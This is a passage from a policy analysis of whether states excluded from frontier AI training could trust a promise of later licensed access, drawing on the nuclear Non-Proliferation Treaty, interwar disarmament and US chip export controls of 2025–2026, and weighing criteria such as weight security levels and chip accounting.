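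In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding judgment from the International Court of Justice by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and of these only Britain belongs to the treaty. The Court dismissed the three cases in October 2016 without considering whether anyone had negotiated in good faith. The majority held that it had no jurisdiction because no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed. In its view, the three governments could not have known by then that the Marshall Islands opposed their conduct. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

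A few months later, Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. It now excludes claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agree to let the Court decide.

### Whether disarmament was the price, and whether anyone paid it

An excluded state might conclude that the nuclear powers broke their promise to disarm in return for other states forgoing nuclear weapons, and that a similar promise about AI should not be trusted.

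There is good evidence that states without nuclear weapons signed the treaty partly in return for the disarmament pledge. Harries thinks that without Article VI it would have been very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to get enough states to sign. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the negotiators that the treaty would not last without some progress on disarmament. In APLN's *Disarmament in Retreat*, H.M.G.S. Palihakkara, a former Sri Lankan foreign secretary who advised the president of the 1995 conference, calls the treaty a contract based on mutual obligations and accuses the nuclear powers of ignoring theirs. The law professor Daniel Joyner also reads the treaty as an exchange, though a reviewer for the Arms Control Association complained that he used facts selectively.

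But disarmament was probably not the main thing these states wanted from the treaty. They had watched the superpowers reject every specific version of the pledge, and most of them signed anyway. A state that gave up the bomb gained some assurance that its neighbours would do the same, and allies of the superpowers also received protection. West Germany and Japan demanded a commitment to disarmament while negotiating with Washington over how American nuclear weapons would defend them. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes such arrangements as transactional, since a state had to drop its nuclear ambitions to get the protection. An analysis for the European Leadership Network disputes that nuclear restraint is a painful sacrifice.

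In the model from the previous section, this means the interim benefits alone were worth more to many states than going their own way, so they could join even if they had little faith in the disarmament pledge. India, which was already moving towards a weapon, held out for specific disarmament steps and never joined.

An AI licensing regime would probably offer weaker benefits of this kind. A state is clearly safer if its neighbour has no nuclear weapons. It gains less from knowing that its neighbour is not training frontier models, unless it expects those models to arm an enemy or escape human control. It would also remain exposed to the models that the leading states train. The promise of later access would therefore have to give excluded states more of their reason to join than Article VI ever did.

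Whether the nuclear powers have kept their disarmament pledge depends on what it required. Ford reads it as requiring an honest attempt to negotiate. He notes that the drafters wrote clear commands elsewhere in the treaty, so they could have required states to conclude negotiations if they had meant to. The preamble also links the elimination of arsenals to a future treaty on general disarmament, and presents an easing of international tension as a way to make disarmament possible. Ford regards the thirteen steps of 2000 as political recommendations, which the conference never made binding. In 2007, with the American arsenal far below its peak of 32,500 weapons, he judged his country's record excellent.

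The negotiating history supports Ford's reading of what the drafters meant. But his test still requires the nuclear powers to seek negotiations, which makes it much less favourable to them in 2026. Kimball finds that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating with each other to limit or reduce their arsenals, and concludes that none of the treaty's five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be complying.

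However, Ford's argument that nobody can negotiate alone lets each nuclear power blame the others. At the 2026 conference, the United States said that it had proposed talks among several nuclear powers, while Russia and China blamed Washington for not pursuing a successor to New START. Leading states could use the same excuse in an AI regime if they had to agree on every licence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the United States and China each veto decisions, so either could tell a rejected applicant that the other had refused. Publishing each government's vote and its reasons would make that excuse harder to use.

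The nuclear powers have made large cuts to their arsenals since the 1980s, but this probably doesn't show that Article VI made them do it. They nearly doubled the world's stock in the sixteen years after the treaty took effect and began the deep cuts only as the Cold War ended. Now that relations are hostile again, they have let the last limits lapse. This is what one would expect if governments disarmed when it suited them, with or without a pledge. The smaller number of warheads therefore gives an excluded state little reason to think that leading states would keep a promise against their interests.

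### Whether slow disarmament weakens compliance

The nuclear powers would have a stronger reason to keep their pledge if other states responded to a breach by relaxing their own restraint. Researchers disagree about whether this happens.

*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) compares the logic of arguments that disarmament does or does not affect other states' behaviour through security, bargaining within the regime, norms, domestic politics and individual psychology. It does not test these arguments statistically. Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation. In his summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he calls the likely effect modest.

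Knopf expects the effect of disarmament to vary between countries. A government that worries about a non-nuclear neighbour may not care what the nuclear powers do, but Indian leaders often cited China's bomb as a reason for wanting their own. Disarmament could even backfire if America's allies lost confidence in American protection. Knopf gives most weight to fairness. States that feel cheated may refuse to accept stricter inspections or help enforce the treaty, even though they do not want nuclear weapons to spread.

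*US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig, 2016) found no relationship between the size of the American nuclear arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. It also found no relationship between arsenal size and sensitive nuclear assistance to other countries, or votes on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council.

This is evidence against a simple link between warhead numbers and proliferation, but it does not settle whether broken promises matter. Knopf had argued that non-nuclear states judge the nuclear powers less by how many warheads they have than by policies that suggest they intend to keep them permanently. The Security Council is also a poor place to look for resentment among excluded states, since it has only fifteen members and the five nuclear powers hold permanent seats.

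In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested whether treaty membership itself reduces proliferation. States choose whether to join, so members may simply be the ones that never wanted the bomb. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they addressed this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with similar non-members. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If these chances stayed constant for ten years, about 50 per cent of non-members and 11 per cent of members would try.

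The method cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from states' hidden intentions, because a government that wants the bomb has reason to hide that aim. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* also concludes that the treaty probably restrained states, mainly because inspections made cheating easier to detect. These results suggest that states can keep their side of a bargain for decades even when the other side largely fails to fulfill its promise.

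The behaviour of dissatisfied members supports this view. Only North Korea has withdrawn from the nuclear treaty. In 2017, more than 120 states backed a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, a move Boothby calls an understandable "protest vote". No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban.

The treaty's stability is good for non-proliferation, but it makes the disarmament pledge less credible. If the non-nuclear states will comply anyway, the nuclear powers lose little by delaying disarmament. An excluded state should expect the same problem with an AI regime that it cannot easily leave.

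However, Knopf's point about stricter rules might matter more for AI. The nuclear regime could survive when some states refused additional inspections, because the material needed for a bomb has not changed. An AI regime that limits capability would have to lower its compute threshold repeatedly as algorithms improve. If the rules required their consent, excluded states that felt cheated could damage the regime by refusing the next reduction.

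### A promise to disarm and a promise to admit

In Article VI of the treaty, the five nuclear powers promised to give up their own weapons, but they never promised that other states could acquire them. The cutoff date for qualifying as a nuclear power had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so the two classes of state could become equal only if the five disarmed. A path to an AI licence would be a new kind of promise, because the leading states would keep their position and let others reach it too. The failure of Article VI is therefore only indirect evidence about whether the leading states would keep that promise.

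Granting a licence would in some respects be easier than disarming. A leading state would not have to give up its own models, or wait for its rivals to give up theirs. Everyone could also see whether an applicant had received its licence, whereas governments can argue for decades about what counts as negotiating in good faith.

But a late entrant would have fewer allies than the states seeking disarmament. Almost every non-nuclear state says it wants the nuclear powers to disarm. Many excluded states would have no prospect of training a frontier model themselves, and some would fear a neighbour that could, so they might side with the leading states against an application. The leading states could also argue that each new licence increases the danger the regime exists to limit, and nobody can argue against disarmament in the same way.

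Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy, is a closer precedent than Article VI because it promises access to states that follow the rules. Here too, the suppliers decided what the promise meant in practice. After India's test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on guidelines for sensitive exports, including those to treaty members. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had built nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. More recently, according to Hanson, Australia's permission to acquire highly enriched nuclear material for submarines reinforced the view that the treaty favours Western nuclear states. A late entrant in AI would depend on chip suppliers in much the same way.

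### Germany's promise of equality, 1919–1933

Franz Josef Strauss, a West German minister, attacked the nuclear treaty in the late 1960s as "a new Versailles". The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 had limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and forbidden it tanks, submarines and military aircraft. According to the introduction to these clauses, their purpose was to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". German governments argued that the victors had therefore promised to disarm as well. The French government saw general disarmament as an aim, and did not accept that Germany's obligations depended on it. Like Article VI, the text set no date or measure for general disarmament.

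A world disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. Germany demanded equal treatment and walked out that summer. On 11 December, Britain, France, Italy and the United States agreed with Germany that it should have equality of rights within a system that provided security for all nations, and Germany returned to the talks. This came closer to a promise of admission than anything in the nuclear treaty, since the other four powers could make Germany equal either by reducing their own forces or by letting it rearm. But the declaration did not specify when equality would begin, or who would decide whether the system provided enough security.

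Hitler became chancellor seven weeks later. By October 1933 the British, with French and American support, favoured a trial period of about four years during which inspectors would supervise armaments and Germany would not receive the weapons forbidden at Versailles. On 14 October Germany left the conference and the League of Nations, complaining that the other powers had denied it the equality they had promised.

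The broken promise was one cause of Germany's exit, but probably not the main one. The German army had been evading the limits since the 1920s, partly by training with tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union. Hitler told his commanders within days of taking office that he meant to rebuild the armed forces, and he would very likely have rejected any supervision that got in the way. The complaint about equality gave him a justification that many Germans accepted, including opponents of his party, and he put the withdrawal to a referendum in November.

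The delay had also changed who would receive the concession. In the 1920s the victors could have given it to German governments that wanted better relations, although those governments were already secretly breaking the rules. By 1933 France had good reason to insist on a trial period, because the new government in Berlin was far more dangerous than those that had first asked for equality.

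## Access by permission: American chip and model controls in 2025 and 2026

A state is entitled to something if meeting the published conditions is enough to get it. It has only permission if another government can still refuse after the state meets them, or can withdraw what it has granted. An excluded state that gives up frontier training would want its future licence to be an entitlement, because permission depends on what the leading states want at the time.

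No state has applied for such a licence, so the nearest real test is the experience of the many states that have sought American chips and models. The American rules are national export controls. Other governments gave up nothing in return for them, so the United States broke no bargain by changing them. The rules still show how stable access is when one leading state decides alone.

### Three tiers of countries

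The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer and its parent company were based.

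| Tier | Places | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence, if the buyer certified that it would follow certain conditions | No licence, if the buyer stored them securely |
| Middle | Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then refusal | Presumption of refusal |
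| Bottom | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal |

The last column covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers keep the weights, or trained parameters, private. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A company in a middle-tier country could therefore have trained a large closed model at home and still needed American approval to send it to most other places.

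The national cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap equaled roughly 50,000 H100s. A country running all of them at full theoretical speed would have needed nearly four months to match the computation used to train Grok 4, and considerably longer in practice. The cap therefore allowed training not far behind the 2025 frontier, but it would not rise before 2028, while the Bureau expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade.

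Companies could go well beyond the national cap by becoming "validated end users", which meant the Bureau had approved their data centres in advance. By 2027 each validated company from the middle tier could have held about 320,000 H100s in each country where it had approval, and these would not have counted towards the country's cap. In return, the company had to secure its buildings and networks, cut ties with the Chinese military, disclose its customers and report twice a year.

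A middle-tier company that did all this could have earned more chips but would still have stayed behind. The Bureau set the schedule of allowances about twelve months, or one generation, below the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. A licensing regime could admit late entrants on similar terms, with a training limit that rises every year but always stays below the frontier. The leading states could then say they had kept their promise of a licence, though the licence would be worth much less than the applicant had expected.

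The rule also treated applicants differently by where they came from. A company from the top tier could apply for a "universal" status that covered data centres in most of the world. The Bureau would normally decide within 30 days of a complete application and could not add to the published requirements. This was close to an entitlement, although the Bureau still had to be satisfied on national security. A company from the middle tier needed separate approval for each country, and the Bureau could impose further requirements depending on the location or seek assurances from the local government first. Approval therefore remained at the Bureau's discretion even if the company followed the published guidelines.

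### Whether a country could move up

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose the 18 partners because their governments had taken measures against diversion, the passing of controlled goods to forbidden buyers. It also said their business environment would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

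A government can act on the first of these reasons by passing export laws and hiring customs inspectors. It has much less control over the second, which depends on how American officials see their own interests. The Bureau did not set a measurable standard for either. Neither the supplement that lists the partners nor the section on licensing policy contains a procedure for another country to apply to join the list. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on it. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the middle tier with no stated way out.

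The United States could, however, as much as double a middle-tier country's cap, to roughly 100,000 H100s, if the country's government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. American officials would decide whether the assurances were appropriate and how large an increase they justified. The Bureau promised to name such countries in a second part of the supplement. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulations, shows that this second list was still empty in July 2025. The Bureau had stopped applying the rule by then, so the empty list is weak evidence of how it would have treated applicants.

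The Diffusion Rule was more predictable for middle-tier countries than most export controls. The Bureau published exact quantities covering three years and presumed approval below the cap, so a government could plan a data centre without guessing how officials would judge it. An excluded state that wanted only a moderate supply of chips had something close to an entitlement, but the rule offered much less to a state that wanted to reach the frontier.

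### Four months from publication to abandonment

The government justified the rule mainly as a way to prevent diversion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips that they could not import directly. The Bureau worried even more about model weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It feared that advanced models would help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. It also argued that delaying the spread of weights would give developers time to understand each generation of models and prepare safeguards.

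Chip companies and partner governments objected. When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, the Commerce Department endorsed much of their criticism. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The critics also argued that buyers who could not rely on American chips would look for another supplier.

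Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May. Instead, the Bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The repeal and replacement took another eighteen months. Until then, the rule formally remained in place, and companies could not be sure which parts of it still reflected official policy, as the same firm noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

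Most middle-tier countries gained from the change, because they escaped the cap. But a government that had spent early 2025 preparing security assurances to seek a larger allowance would have got nothing for them. The officials who wrote the rule may well have intended to honour it, but they left office a week after it took effect, and their successors had no duty to those who had relied on it.

### The rule of November 2026

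In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. Ten months later the Bureau tightened the rules for five countries not under an arms embargo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, within days of its release. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A data centre anywhere in the world also needs a licence if it supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold given by Morrison Foerster works out at about 760 H100s. The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

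The Bureau listed the five countries because it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. Much of the recent concern was about Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports allegations that the company passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspectors. The American government also wanted to stop Chinese developers from renting abroad the chips they could not buy at home, which controls on chip sales alone do not prevent.

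The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule's summary describes this power but not how a country could get off the list. The detailed provisions may cover removal, but the summary gives a listed government no target, such as a maximum number of missing chips or a required number of inspections. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so the Bureau may still change the list or explain how to leave it.

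Cooperation with American investigators did not keep a country off the list. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, according to Ang. The raid showed that Indonesia was willing to help, but the officials found unused server racks with the chips missing, which supported the American suspicion that buyers there had sent chips elsewhere. Singapore had opened its own investigation. Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests.

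Governments responded cautiously in public. Singapore said it would work with Washington to secure "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, and a Thai vice-minister said that Thailand was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely. Malaysia told its data centres to comply. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. These data centres need a steady supply of new chips, so Malaysia has a lot to lose by quarrelling with the main supplier. A late entrant that built its industry while waiting for a licence would be in the same position.

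The rule exempts companies with an American parent if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The exemption may reduce the risk of diversion, since the American government has more power over its own companies. But a country can then host a large stock of advanced chips while its own developers struggle to buy any.

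The expert agency may not control such decisions either. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press statement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A foreign government that had spent years satisfying the Bureau's licensing officers could find that other parts of the administration had changed the requirements.

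### Finished models and "trusted partners"

The Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on using American models over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented this as an advantage of the rule, saying that people abroad could benefit from the most advanced systems while the weights and the largest clusters stayed in safer places.

On 12 June 2026, however, an American government directive suspended foreign access to two models made by Anthropic, a leading American developer. The suspension has since ended, but it showed that the United States can cut off access to finished models as well as chips, and can do so faster. A data centre keeps working after an export ban until its chips wear out or become obsolete, but a service on a foreign company's servers can stop the same day. Cheap access to finished models is therefore worth less to an excluded state as a reward for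 waiting.

The G7 has discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Governments can reasonably require trust when a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, and they cannot always publish the intelligence that makes them doubt an applicant. But an applicant that does not know the criteria for trust cannot work towards meeting them or show that a refusal was unfair. A partner may also lose its trusted status after an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs or a war.

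Singapore shows that a good relationship with Washington does not guarantee an exemption from American controls. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, told an audience in San Francisco that cooperation with Washington still covered a wide range of areas. Ng notes that Anthropic had opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government in October to exchange technical knowledge on AI safety. The new licence requirement followed in November and applied to Singaporean companies too, though American officials may have had good reasons for it.

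### What an excluded state could do instead

An unreliable permission is more acceptable to a state that has no alternative. Several are now available, mostly from China.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could end up limited to a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to governments that resent being in a lower American tier. The organisation could share training and technical standards with them, but they would still need chips, which China's own developers also want.

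States that turn to Chinese hardware may also lose access to American chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, a validated company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips from China. The Bureau announced the end of that rule in May 2025 and warned the same day that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Huawei chips, but the minister's office soon retracted the remarks. A small state may therefore find it hard to keep both suppliers while it decides whether to join a licensing regime.

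Open-weight models are easier to combine with American supplies. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone with enough chips can download and run them. A developer can stop releasing new versions but cannot take back the copies people already have, so an open model is more dependable than a subscription to a better one.

The best open models are also close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap may be wider for dangerous abilities, since Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. Even so, a government that lost access to American models could replace them with open models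 roughly as good as the American ones were several months earlier.

Leading states can offer excluded states the use of advanced models while they wait, but the offer is less attractive if a state that refuses can download models almost as good. In the starting case of the waiting model, if open models raised the value of refusing from 30 to 38, the confidence in the promise that a state needs before accepting would rise from 0.41 to 0.58.

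The size of this effect depends on whether China joins the regime. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China would help run a ban on large training runs, and new open models near the frontier would stop appearing. Excluded states could keep the old ones, which would be as good as any others while the ban held. If American allies formed a regime without China, as Belfield thinks more likely, Chinese companies could keep publishing new models, and refusing to join would remain attractive for as long as they did.

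China may also tighten access to its AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

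The draft does not affect today's open models, and it treats open-source exports fairly leniently. But it gives Beijing a way to decide which future models can leave the country. A state that turned to China to avoid needing American permission could then need Chinese permission for its next model, and it would have no better claim to receive it.

### Using a released model and training a new one

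A government with a downloaded model can run it on its own machines without sending data abroad, adapt it to local languages, build public services on it and train it further. The Diffusion Rule allowed developers to add at least 2×10²⁵ operations of training, about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, to an open model without bringing the result under its controls. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set the limit for further training two hundred times lower.

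None of this lets the government build the next frontier model from scratch. Published weights are the result of a training run and do not include the data, the failed experiments or the engineers who learned from them. The government would still need the chips for a large run. A state that only adapts other people's models may therefore stay three months behind for years, then fall further behind quickly once the releases stop.

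Open models are thus a good substitute if a state mainly wants to use AI, and such a state may have little interest in a licence anyway. They are a poorer substitute if a state has the money and engineers to train its own models, especially if it wants to be sure that no foreign government can decide what its next model will be. The leading states most need restraint from these capable states. Free access to released models would not be enough to secure it, and the American record since January 2025 gives those states little reason to accept a permission instead of an entitlement.

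## What makes a qualification criterion objective

An excluded state can treat a licence as an entitlement only if someone other than the leading states can tell when that state has met the conditions. An objective criterion is a published condition that a third party can check, with the same result whoever the applicant is. Candidate criteria for an AI licence come from proposals and the practice of AI developers. The Antarctic Treaty and the European Union offer evidence on how governments apply such criteria to real applicants.

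### Five tests

An excluded state could plan around a criterion that meets five conditions. The regime must publish it before the state gives up frontier training, and a third party must be able to verify whether the state has met it. The state must be able to meet it by its own efforts and without undue hardship. The criterion must stay the same long enough for the state to reach it, and the leading states must meet it too.

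A criterion that passes only some of these tests can still leave a state with no way to qualify. The nuclear treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1967. That definition is public, stable and easy to check, but the date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no other state could meet it. The American Diffusion Rule listed the members of its top tier but set no measurable standard for joining them.

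A regime could update its rules and still give applicants stability by making changes on published dates and judging each applicant by the version in force when it applied. Without such protection, a government could spend years building a secure data centre and find at inspection that the standard had changed.

Equal application is partly a matter of fairness, but it also helps protect the other tests from manipulation. A leading state that must meet a criterion itself is also burdened if the criterion is too strict. If the criterion binds only newcomers, the leading state can tighten it whenever a serious applicant comes close to meeting it, without restricting its own developers.

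### States, projects and moving thresholds

Qualification criteria can apply to a state's laws, regulator and customs service, or to a single project, such as a developer, data centre or training run. Trager and colleagues propose certifying states, while Belfield's agency would monitor projects, though he sees the two approaches as points on a spectrum.

A late entrant can pass a law and train inspectors before it has a frontier developer, but it cannot show how safely its companies train frontier models until they are licensed to do so. The state therefore has to qualify first, without that record, and its developers can then apply for licences project by project.

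Regimes also have to choose between fixed thresholds, which are easy to check but become outdated as algorithms improve, and thresholds that move with the frontier. Applicants cannot plan if officials lower a threshold whenever they think the frontier has moved, but a published formula would make planning easier. For example, a threshold could start at 10²⁶ FLOP and fall by a factor of three each year, matching the estimated improvement in algorithms, which would bring it to about 4×10²³ FLOP after five years. States could calculate each year's threshold in advance.

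Someone would still have to check that algorithms were improving at the assumed rate. Trager and colleagues note that regulators could estimate this from the computation developers used and the benchmark scores they achieved, without learning the algorithms. This works only while benchmarks can still measure differences between models. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have already saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

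A safety standard tied to "best current practice" would be even harder on late entrants. To catch up, they would have to improve faster than the leading developers, who have more staff and more models to learn from.

### Entry terms in the two main proposals

Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a state's certification depends on its laws and its ability to enforce them. The licensing rules they sketch would require developers to describe their data, hardware and training procedures before training a model. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

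An auditor could check much of this against statutes and purchase records. A state's ability to enforce its laws is harder to measure. Trager and colleagues suggest an assessment like that of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, which judges countries on eleven outcomes as well as on their laws. This guards against a government that passes an exemplary law and ignores it, but the outcome ratings depend on the assessors' opinions.

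The scheme is designed to be attainable. A small state could ask the international organisation to monitor its firms instead of paying to build its own technical agency. There is a precedent for such help in civil aviation. After the UN's aviation agency audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until the country had resolved a significant safety concern.

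The scheme treats leading states differently. Trager and colleagues expect them to oversee their own developers, because international inspectors might learn dangerous techniques or trade secrets and pass them on. The organisation would still audit the national regulators, but international inspectors would examine firms in a small state that used the monitoring service and not those in the United States.

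Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement sets two conditions. A state must verifiably commit to certain safe and secure chip practices, including tracking its advanced chips, and the international agency must find that the state complies with the agency's safeguards. States that pass "are then permitted" to buy advanced chips in large quantities, which comes close to an entitlement. Exclusion need not be permanent, but a state that later complies is not guaranteed a reassessment. The promise would be much firmer if the participating states had to reassess within, say, ninety days and lift the restriction if the agency confirmed compliance.

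Belfield does not directly answer the charge that the agreement would divide states unfairly. He argues that it would give China a way to regain access to chips, but that answers a different complaint. His general reply is that critics must reckon with export controls that already affect the whole market and have support from both American parties. The agreement may improve on that situation and still be unfair. His design suggests a better answer, because participating states must themselves follow the agency's safeguards, whereas the nuclear treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. If the agency enforced the safeguards equally, the agreement would divide states only by whether they complied, and any state could qualify by complying.

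### Six candidate criteria

| Criterion | What to measure | Who could measure it | Where judgement returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic regulator with real powers | Legal powers, staff, enforcement record | International auditors | Whether it would stop the country's leading company |
| Security of model weights | Defences and the results of staged break-ins | Accredited testers with inside access | Which attackers a developer must withstand |
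| Acceptance of monitoring | Access for inspectors and instruments | The inspectors themselves | Which secrets a state may withhold |
| Chip accounting | Chips found against chips registered | Inspectors, using chip makers' records | Whether a missing chip broke or was sold |
| Safety cases | Evidence that a planned run is acceptably safe | Independent assessors | What counts as acceptable |
| No diversion to others | Exports, customers, investigations | Customs services and inspectors | Whether a state allowed a leak or suffered one |

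For the regulator test, an auditor can easily check the law to see whether the regulator may refuse a training run or enter a data centre without notice, and can count its inspectors. A late entrant's regulator will have no record of using those powers against a frontier developer, so auditors might watch it handle a smaller run or a staged violation instead. RAND, an American research organisation, has outlined several ways to enforce AI security standards, including a government regime, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation. Self-regulation would fail the test of third-party checking, and a consortium would let applicants' future competitors judge them.

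#### Security of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so every licence would probably require some protection against theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
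| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies, pursuing a top priority |

In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. Two years later, two people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below it (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. A licensing regime would face the same objection unless its testers worked inside the company. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic put state attackers with previously unknown exploits outside the scope of its safeguards and said that no frontier developer could stop them.

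A regime that required SL3 would therefore set a demanding but realistic standard, which some incumbents might narrowly fail. SL5 would be much harder to meet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard for it, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get American systems there. If developers in the United States need such an effort, few late entrants could reach SL5 alone. Leading states that required it only of newcomers would exclude almost all of them while appearing to apply a legitimate standard.

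The levels also become harder to meet over time, because they refer to attackers and attackers improve. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. If AI lets small groups attack like large ones, a developer that doesn't improve its defences will drop a level. To keep the criterion stable, a regime could turn each level into a list of required defences and revise the list on fixed dates.

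Weights are also only part of what a thief might want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model. An engineer can convey some of these techniques in a brief conversation, and no inspector can certify that this hasn't happened.

#### Monitoring and chip accounting

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that outsiders could verify, now or in the near future, how much computing power a developer has and how it uses that power, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed declared safety procedures. Present methods cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings. A state can therefore prove that it accepts specified inspections, but not that its models have no dangerous tendencies.

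Verification methods need to be ready before a regime makes them a condition. Experts disagree about whether chips could carry built-in checks that rival states would trust. Some estimate that developing them would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Simpler devices, such as tamper-detecting power meters attached to existing machines, would be a safer basis for a criterion. States will also want to keep some things secret, so the regime should list in advance what inspectors may not see. Otherwise inspectors would have to judge each excuse for withholding something.

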